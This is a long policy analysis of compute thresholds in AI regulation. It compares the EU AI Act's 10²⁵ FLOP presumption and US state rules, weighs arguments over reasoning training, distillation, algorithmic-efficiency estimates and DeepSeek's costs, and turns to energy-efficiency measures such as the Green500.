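The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it. A recital to the Act (an explanatory passage) counts compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data towards the total, as well as the main training run. Commission guidelines from July 2025 add a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all.

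The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure by a delegated act, without a new law, and must do so when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still has the original number. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

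The number now has more serious consequences. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but kept the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

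American states use a compute threshold ten times as high and add a test of the company's size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must, among other duties, publish a transparency report when releasing it. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure, and Illinois's SB 315 also combines compute with revenue.

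The first prominent compute thresholds were in a US executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Companies had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if its training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of clusters with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ FLOP/s also had to report them, whatever they used them for. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, or half as many with 8-bit numbers. A cluster of that speed, running at 40 per cent of its peak, would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the two thresholds would have applied to developers of roughly the same size.

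### Heim and Koessler's case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue that more training compute predicts lower error in training, that lower error tends to bring greater capability, and that greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise, so compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend it because regulators need a measure before a model is trained, when no one can test its capabilities. A developer about to spend millions of dollars on a training run has to plan it, and can therefore estimate the compute beforehand.

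Compute is also hard to game. A developer that trains with less compute to stay below a threshold will normally get a worse model, whereas it could lower its score on a benchmark without giving up much real capability. A cloud company can check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model or the data. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because reaching it is expensive. Assuming an optimistic price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, for the chips alone.

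From this they conclude that regulators should use a threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely. A crude measure can justify light duties such as notification and testing, and the test results can then justify heavier ones. Regulators in other fields already use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and the EU requires online platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users.

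*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) supports this by arguing that if a compute threshold only triggers registration, the worst result of including a harmless model is some unnecessary paperwork. This is convincing about harmless models above the threshold, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below it, which a regulator relying on the threshold will never examine. The EU can partly remedy this by designating models individually, but officials must first learn that a model needs their attention.

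### Hooker's case against

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker concluded that the existing thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, she headed the research arm of the AI company Cohere, which summarised her case for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, better training methods and new designs, all of which can be made without adding many FLOP.

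She compares the models by parameter count, however, which exaggerates the difference in training compute. Falcon 180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion, so by the formula above they took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The Llama model has less than a twentieth of the parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. This is still a large saving, consistent with the general fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Increasingly capable models will therefore fall below a fixed threshold over time.

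Hooker also doubts that anyone can say where a threshold belongs. Researchers often base scaling laws on fewer than 100 models, and the laws are poor at predicting which skills will appear at which scale, with a few exceptions such as writing code. No government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. This is a serious objection to any claim that danger begins at 10²⁵ FLOP, but it is less damaging to a filter, which only has to place the models most likely to have new and dangerous skills above the line. The regulator can then set the exact line according to how many models it has the staff to examine.

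The biological threshold in the US order illustrates both of her complaints. At least one model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without seeming to pose a decidedly different risk from earlier models. A developer could also have avoided it by keeping biological data below half of the training data, because the general threshold, a thousand times higher, would then have applied. The rules also leave unclear whether to add up the training compute of five models when a product passes each request through all of them in turn. And they treat two models with the same training compute alike even if only one has had safety training.

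She proposes replacing it with a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60 per cent of the median. But the number of models examined would depend heavily on which models are ranked. Five per cent of 400 notable models is 20, while 5 per cent of 100,000 models on a public website is 5,000, and anyone could raise that number by uploading small models.

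Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes the laws and overlooks the limited role thresholds play in them. They are right about the EU, where exceeding the threshold creates a presumption that a provider can contest. Their answer on later improvements has held up less well. Both sides cite an estimate that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Heim and Koessler suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for this, and did not expect such techniques to let a model skip several generations. They also advised counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because fine-tuning usually added around 1 per cent to the total.

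### Gains that the count misses

Reasoning models made that advice look doubtful within a year. In 2025, writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI described three faults in compute thresholds, beginning with the assumption that every FLOP adds equally to capability. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably built from GPT-4o with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77 per cent. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, the scores were 50 and 95 per cent. The writers' best guess is that the reasoning training took less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. If so, a developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, add reasoning training of this kind and remain under the EU threshold.

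OpenAI has not published the compute of either model, and part of the gain comes from o1-high spending longer on each answer, which is inference rather than training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example because the scores come from the same model at two points in its reasoning training. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent, using about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. At the time, compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing by a factor of four to five a year. The faster growth would have to slow once reasoning training took up most of the budget, but by then a count that left it out would miss most of the training compute.

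Developers also use compute that the usual total leaves out. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early student, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with 3 per cent of the compute, and Meta trained two of its Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one. Rules normally count only the student's training. Developers also use models to write training data, which took about a quarter of the pre-training compute for Microsoft's phi-4. They also train reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data but the US order did not, and neither counted the compute used for reward models.

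Counting all the compute behind a model would also cause problems. If training a teacher model took 10²⁶ FLOP, counting that compute toward its student models would put every student above the EU threshold, however small and weak. Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that contributes directly to changes in the released model's weights, with specific exceptions. They concede that each definition will encourage developers to design around it.

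The remaining fault is that training compute doesn't account for improvements made after training. Tools such as web search and a place to run code can make a model much more useful without any additional training compute, and OpenAI's o3 did much better in tests with tools than without them. Letting a model think longer can also help. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that normally needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ in a system that makes many attempts at each problem. It finds that every existing threshold counts training and that none imposes duties tied to inference.

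This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the normal inference compute, because its performance levels off. The paper also explains that lawmakers cannot easily add inference to the threshold, because the total would depend on how the model is used. The same model could exceed the threshold for one customer but not for another.

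A later case supports the 2025 criticisms. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was clearly more capable, but Epoch AI estimated that it probably took less compute to train. OpenAI appears to have gained more from reasoning training on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run.

### How many models will cross

More models also exceed a fixed threshold every year, because training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many will do so. It assumes that the total compute used for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers will use 40 per cent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent afterwards. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 per cent of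 training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The first two rows are running totals, and the last counts only each year's new models.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
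| New models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every true count fell within the 90 per cent interval. This gives the method only limited support, because they had used data from those same years to build it and some of the intervals are very wide. Their data also omit obscure models, which makes the totals too low. But the count also includes some models that will not be on sale in Europe and some older ones that will have been withdrawn.

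Even so, the EU will probably have far more models above its compute threshold than it can study closely. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommend raising the EU's to 10²⁶ FLOP. Kumar and Manning project a median of 47 models above 10²⁶ at the end of 2027, almost the same as the number above 10²⁵ at the end of 2025, so the higher threshold would delay the problem by about two years.

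### Thresholds that follow the frontier

Regulators could instead set the threshold at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. The advantage is that the number of new models covered stays steady at 14 to 16 a year, as the last row of the table shows. The threshold would also still cover a model like GPT-5, which is more capable than a model trained with more compute, as long as it used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

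But the threshold would depend on a number that developers often keep secret, and one company's training run would change another's duties. Suppose the largest run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵. If a rival then completes a run of 2 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 2 × 10²⁶, and a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is no longer covered, although it is no safer than before. Regulators could keep older models in scope and apply the moving threshold only to new ones. The rules would then cover about 60 models by the end of 2028, counting from 2025, still far fewer than 165.

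How a compute threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants early warning of new capabilities should raise it as frontier models use more compute. One who thinks a certain capability is dangerous wherever it appears should lower it as algorithms improve, unless society has learned to cope with that capability in the meantime. Erben and colleagues propose twice-yearly reviews that consider both algorithmic progress and the number of models in scope. Reviews would be easier to run than an automatic formula, but the EU already has the power to update its threshold and has been slow to use it.

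### Testing capability directly

Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than training compute does, and the AI Act already allows the Commission to use benchmarks when classifying models. Their main weakness as a first filter is that a developer can run them only once there is a model to test. The scores also depend on the test conditions. If a law applied to models that scored above 80 per cent on some benchmark, a model that scored 70 per cent by itself and 90 per cent with tools would be covered only if it were tested with tools. A rule would have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the inference budget, and prevent developers from deliberately lowering their models' scores.

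Tests are more useful when combined with compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look for models that perform unusually well for their declared training compute, since the developer may have left something out. However, distillation or a better algorithm could produce the same discrepancy with an honest declaration. The researchers also suggest keeping a register of large clusters and their owners, because undeclared training runs are most likely to be found there, so cluster size would help to enforce a rule about models.

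### Rules for companies

A rule can also apply to a whole company, an option mentioned in a paper from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI. Regulators would then not have to decide whether a fine-tuned model counts as new or how much of a teacher model's compute to count toward its student. The rule could also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases.

Revenue is easy to test, but it measures sales rather than the ability to train dangerous models. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, a seventh of California's revenue limit. A well-funded start-up could pay for such a run before it had sold anything. It would still have SB 53's basic duties, but not the duty to publish a risk framework. California must also still measure compute, because a company's revenue matters only if it develops a model above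 10²⁶ operations. The law does not cover a rich company whose models all stay below that line, perhaps through distillation.

The cost of training would be a more direct test of a developer's resources. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, used a threshold of $100 million per model. A fixed dollar threshold corresponds to more FLOP as chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of operations per dollar every 2.1 years, so $100 million would buy four times as much training compute after about four years. A threshold based on a company's total annual spending on AI development would be harder to avoid by splitting the work among several models, and it would cover the start-up with no sales. It would still miss a small company that achieved the same capability cheaply.

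## Algorithmic efficiency and who gains from it

A small company can match an existing capability cheaply if it has better methods than the companies that reached it first. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability, and researchers usually express progress in it as a yearly factor. At 3× a year, a capability that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training two years ago takes 10²⁴ today. Despite its name, algorithmic efficiency covers nearly everything that saves operations, including better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the progress.

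Effective compute adjusts a training run for this progress:

effective compute = C × gᵗ

Effective compute is C × gᵗ, where C is the training compute, g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year, and t is the number of years since a reference date. If g is 3, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to 2023, which means a developer using 2023 methods would have needed nine times as many operations to get an equally good model.

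### How researchers estimate the gain

The most direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to compare how much compute older and newer designs need to reach the same level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this with AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019, developers could match its performance with 44 times less compute, a gain of about 1.7× a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the target. An old design can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so the newer methods seem to add little. It may be unable to reach a hard target with any practical amount of compute, in which case nearly all the improvement is attributed to the newer methods.

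Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a single target by fitting a scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, and N and D are its parameters and training tokens, as before. The other letters are constants, including E, the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. The researchers assumed that better methods act like exponentially growing additions to parameters and data, and estimated the growth rates that best explained the models' scores. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add. If better methods doubled the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months (1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8).

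"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.8× a year, which people usually round to 3×. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3× down to 1.8× a year. Over the same period, growth in physical compute contributed even more to the models' improvement than better methods did.

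Predicting text is some way from what people want models to do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute F and on b, the quality of its methods:

capability = k × ln F + b

The constant k measures how much capability increases with extra compute. Estimating it requires models that differ in compute but not in method, and only three generations of Meta's Llama, with four models each, provided enough data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. Because k is in an exponent, small errors in it greatly change the result. The Llama 2 models alone imply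 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 models 20×. Including statistical error, the range is from 1× a year, which means no progress, to 50×, much faster than anyone had previously estimated.

The highest well-known estimate of the gain is 16× to 60× a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The table shows how soon, at each rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁵, the EU's legal threshold.

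| Estimate | Gain per year | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3× | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, central estimate | about 6× | 1.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, full range | 1× to 50× | never to 7 months |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16× to 60× | 10 to 7 months |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 3× covers only pre-training, while MIRI's figure includes everything developers do to a model afterwards, such as training it to reason. The researchers also fit their trends to different models. The 2025 benchmark study's central estimate of 6× is based on the most capable models, while MIRI's figure is based on those that need the least compute for their level of capability. The benchmark study's estimate rises to 9× when it uses the models with the best methods instead.

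A developer that is catching up can also distil a stronger model, which a pioneer cannot do, but the benchmark study left out distilled models. Other factors make the catch-up rate look higher than it is. Developers may have tuned newer models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Reasoning models also use extra compute on each answer, which isn't included in training compute.

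The catch-up rate is in principle the right one for a government that wants to know when others will be able to copy a capability. But the very high estimates are based on a short period and on benchmark scores that probably overstate recent models' abilities. One to two years seems a reasonable planning assumption for the tenfold fall, though a developer willing to copy a stronger model could achieve it in well under a year.

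### Capability density

Another way to measure efficiency is per parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters that a reference family of models would need to match its performance, divided by the number the model has. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. The paper found that the highest density among openly available models was doubling roughly every three months, or increasing more than tenfold a year.

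Training compute was not necessarily falling at the same rate. If a developer halves a model's parameters and doubles its training data, the training compute stays the same under the 6 × N × D formula. If the smaller model performs as well as the larger one, its density is twice as high. Density is more informative about inference, because a model with fewer parameters needs less memory and fewer operations for each token. It helps predict which capabilities will fit on a phone, but it is a poor guide to the size of cluster needed for training.

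### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that large clusters remain important even though the compute needed for any given capability falls several-fold a year, and a small cluster will soon do what only a large one can do today. They consider better algorithms and cheaper chips together, because both increase the performance a developer gets for a given sum of money.

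Greater algorithmic efficiency has two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given budget, large or small, buys more performance.

Suppose the cost of a fixed capability falls tenfold every two years, and three developers keep their training budgets at $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million. Only the first can afford a capability that costs $1 billion today. The second can afford it in two years and the third in four. But by then the first can train a model that would cost $100 billion with today's chips and methods. The first developer still has a hundred times as much effective compute as the third, so it will tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues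 conclude that governments should watch the largest developers closely and use the time before a capability spreads to prepare defences, for example by having the leaders' models find and fix software vulnerabilities.

The paper also discusses factors that its simple model leaves out. Budgets change over time, and the largest have grown fastest. Leading companies increasingly keep their methods secret and design their own chips, so they gain more from progress than others do. But a small company can use a model without training one. It can pay for access to a leader's model or download one whose developer has released the weights. A government or criminal group might steal one. A leader's advantage in training therefore gives it exclusive use of a capability only if it keeps the model to itself and secures it against theft.

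The leader's advantage also shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger cluster can hardly improve them. In financial trading or litigation, by contrast, a slight advantage can be worth a great deal. Even at a ceiling, an owner with more compute can run more copies of a model, or run them faster. Pilz and colleagues mention this only in passing, but it deserves more emphasis. If two owners have equally good models and one has ten times as much useful compute for inference, that owner can complete about ten times as many tasks.

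### Whether small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually become negligible on most measures that matter. They compare a "meek" developer, which always spends $1,000 per training run, with a leader that starts with the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips (1.4× a year) and better algorithms (2.8× a year), so the meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

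The argument depends on diminishing returns. In the scaling law they use, the reducible error, which is the part that more compute can remove, is proportional to C^−0.155. Halving it takes nearly 90 times as much compute. The difference between the two developers' errors is therefore

gap = A × (3.9ᵗ × C₀)^−0.155 − A × (14ᵗ × C₀)^−0.155

where C₀ is the compute that both start with and t is the time in years. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually close. It first widens, reaching a peak of about 24 per cent of the initial reducible error after 3.3 years. After ten years it is down to 10 per cent, although the leader now spends some 340,000 times as much as the meek developer. After twenty years it is 1.4 per cent. By that time the leader's budget would exceed $100 trillion, about the annual output of the world economy, so in reality its growth would have to slow much earlier,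 which would only help the meek developer. The timing is less certain than the direction. With the exponent from an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years.

The researchers' evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens have come much closer to the best models. But the companies selling these models may have trained them on very large clusters, so the result shows that buyers with small budgets are catching up, not necessarily that developers with small budgets are. When the researchers compared models by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared to stay constant or even grow.

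A more basic difficulty is that a small difference in accuracy can make a large difference in usefulness. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines when the convergence argument holds. Suppose one model fails at one step in 1,000 and another at one in 10,000. They succeed on 99.9 and 99.99 per cent of single steps, a difference few users would notice. On a long task in which every step must succeed, however, the first has an even chance of completing about 690 steps and the second about 6,900, so the second can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

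Fogelson and colleagues prove that two developers' scores always converge if the measure has an upper limit, as a percentage does, and more compute never lowers the score. When the measure has no limit, the scores generally converge only if they grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and most of the unlimited measures in the paper grow much faster. Chess can be measured either way. A cheap phone now beats the world champion, so a larger computer doesn't help someone who only wants to beat people, but it may still help against another chess program.

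The dispute is therefore mainly about how many valuable tasks have a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues had already accepted that small developers catch up on tasks that do. For some dangerous capabilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, most of the harm may become possible as soon as a model is good enough. Fogelson and colleagues argue that restricting a rival's access to chips only delays such a capability, but could preserve a lead on tasks where better performance always brings more advantage. They leave open what happens when a large owner uses its extra compute to do more tasks rather than harder ones. This is a serious omission for a measure of AI power, because an owner can gain by doing more work even if everyone has equally good models.

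### Whether the gains depend on scale

Both sides assume that better algorithms help everyone by the same factor. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They replaced the newer components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a total improvement of 21.7× over the designs of the early 2010s, but the combined changes gave only 7.9×, because some of them solve the same problem.

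Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that are worth more at larger scale. The first is the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of 352×. The second is a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training data, which contributes a further factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360×, but the original estimate was 6.5 times as large.

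At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny training run, the total gain from better algorithms may have been only about 20×, less than the 32× that hardware gained in ten years. The researchers conclude that large developers have benefited far more than small ones from better algorithms, and that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress. A method that only helps at large scale is also hard to discover on a small cluster.

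These conclusions rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and LSTMs have been tuned less than transformers, so the older design may look worse than it is. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning training became common. Even if its conclusions hold, other developers can still imitate the largest owners. A developer that can use 10²⁵ FLOP operates at a scale where the gains are large, so a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today may well come within its reach about as soon as the average rate implies. Those with very small budgets lose most, because they may wait much longer than that. Fogelson and colleagues add that gains of this kind would not change which measures converge in the long run, since they act like faster growth in the leader's budget.

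The study also shows that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design gains 63 per cent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at 2×, so by that measure there is no progress. A forecaster who extended the LSTM-based trend would predict savings that a developer already using transformers would not get.

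### What DeepSeek's costs showed

The Chinese company DeepSeek became the best-known example in this debate after it released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with US export rules. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.6 million. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek later reported that the additional training for R1 cost $294,000, about 5 per cent of V3's figure. Outsiders had estimated that this reasoning training cost a fifth as much as V3's training.

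The $5.6 million is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the servers can do many other jobs over several years, but starting a company like DeepSeek would take far more than $5.6 million.

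Many investors concluded that developers would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025. Some commentators took V3 as proof that US export controls had failed. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, replied that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend. He estimated that efficiency improved about 4× a year. At that rate, a model that cost $30 million to train one year would cost $7.5 million the next, not far from DeepSeek's figure. He argued that companies would spend the savings on better models and that export controls mattered more than ever. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese rivals, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money.

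DeepSeek's results fit the access effect well. A company with a moderate cluster matched, at much lower cost, a capability that others had reached months earlier. The results are poor evidence that large clusters had stopped mattering, because DeepSeek published its methods and the owners of larger clusters could use them too.

### The price of a fixed capability

Falling prices provide a separate check on these estimates. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. Measuring the cost of a whole test avoids the common error of looking only at the price per token. If that price falls tenfold but a reasoning model uses twenty times as many tokens, the cost of an answer doubles.

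Researchers found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Some of this came from sellers cutting their profit margins. To remove that effect, the researchers looked only at models with freely available weights, which any company can host, so competition keeps their prices close to cost. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms accounted for about 3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, as 3.22×, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.54× to 6.75×.

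*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this rate with the 2024 estimate for pre-training and Amodei's guess of 4×, and all three are very close. Their agreement is weaker support than it appears, because one figure is about training, one is about inference, and one is an informed guess. A developer can reduce inference compute by training a smaller model for longer, which doesn't save any training compute, so the training and inference rates need not match. Price declines also varied widely with capability, at 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest.

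Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the leading models became larger and used more tokens on each problem. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it tested its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond disappears when the cost of running the test is held constant. Using a frontier model to its full ability therefore requires more inference compute each year, which favours owners of large clusters, even as last year's capability becomes cheap.

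Cheaper use could also increase the total demand for compute. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) compares the fall in AI prices to James Watt's improvements to the steam engine, which saved coal in each engine but made engines worth using in many more places. It claims that every tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, so that total energy use rises. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. Measuring it would be difficult because models have improved as they have become cheaper, so customers might have bought more anyway. The size of the increase matters to anyone building a cluster. If the compute per task falls tenfold, the owner needs a fifth less capacity when customers ask for eight times as many tasks, but 50% more when they ask for fifteen times as many.

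## Capability per watt and per joule

The electricity supply limits how many tasks a cluster of any size can complete. Several measures therefore divide what a system achieves by the power it draws or the energy it uses. Similar measures were already in use for supercomputers.

### The Green500

The Green500 ranks the supercomputers on the Top500, a list of the fastest, by energy efficiency, measured in gigaflops (billions of operations a second) per watt. According to TOP500 (2026), which publishes both lists, the most efficient in June 2026 was KAIROS at the University of Toulouse, with 73.3 gigaflops per watt. It drew 46 kilowatts and ranked only 446th by speed. China's LineShine was the fastest that month and, TOP500 reported, was still the fastest in November. According to IT-Online, it achieves 52.1 gigaflops per watt and draws about 42 megawatts. LineShine is 29 per cent less efficient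 than KAIROS and about 720 times as fast.

TOP500 notes that when two machines use the same technology, the smaller one tends to be a little more efficient. The top three machines share a design and are within about 5 per cent of one another in efficiency. But the third is smaller than the second, so size alone does not explain their order.

Operators have to measure power with a meter. TOP500's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology* sets three levels of quality, which require meters accurate to 5, 2 or 1 per cent. At the lowest level, an operator may measure part of the machine and scale up the result, while at the highest it must measure everything that takes part in the test. Even so, a machine's listed efficiency does not always equal its listed speed divided by its listed power. For KAIROS, the division gives 66 gigaflops per watt rather than the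 listed 73, and for Capella, a machine in Dresden, it gives 54 rather than 68. The most likely explanation is that the operators measured efficiency in a separate run, with settings chosen to save power. If so, these machines do not reach their listed speed and their listed efficiency at the same time.

The French company Bull built the top three machines on the Green500. Szczepanski (2026), in *Supercomputers*, calls this a real industrial achievement but doubts that it is good evidence of the company's ability to develop the most advanced AI models. The Green500 measures arithmetic per watt, not how well a machine produces the correct answers that AI users want.

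### From operations to correct answers

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, put accuracy in place of operations. The researchers, from Stanford University and the company Together AI, define two ratios:

intelligence per watt = mean accuracy ÷ mean power while answering

intelligence per joule = mean accuracy ÷ mean energy per query

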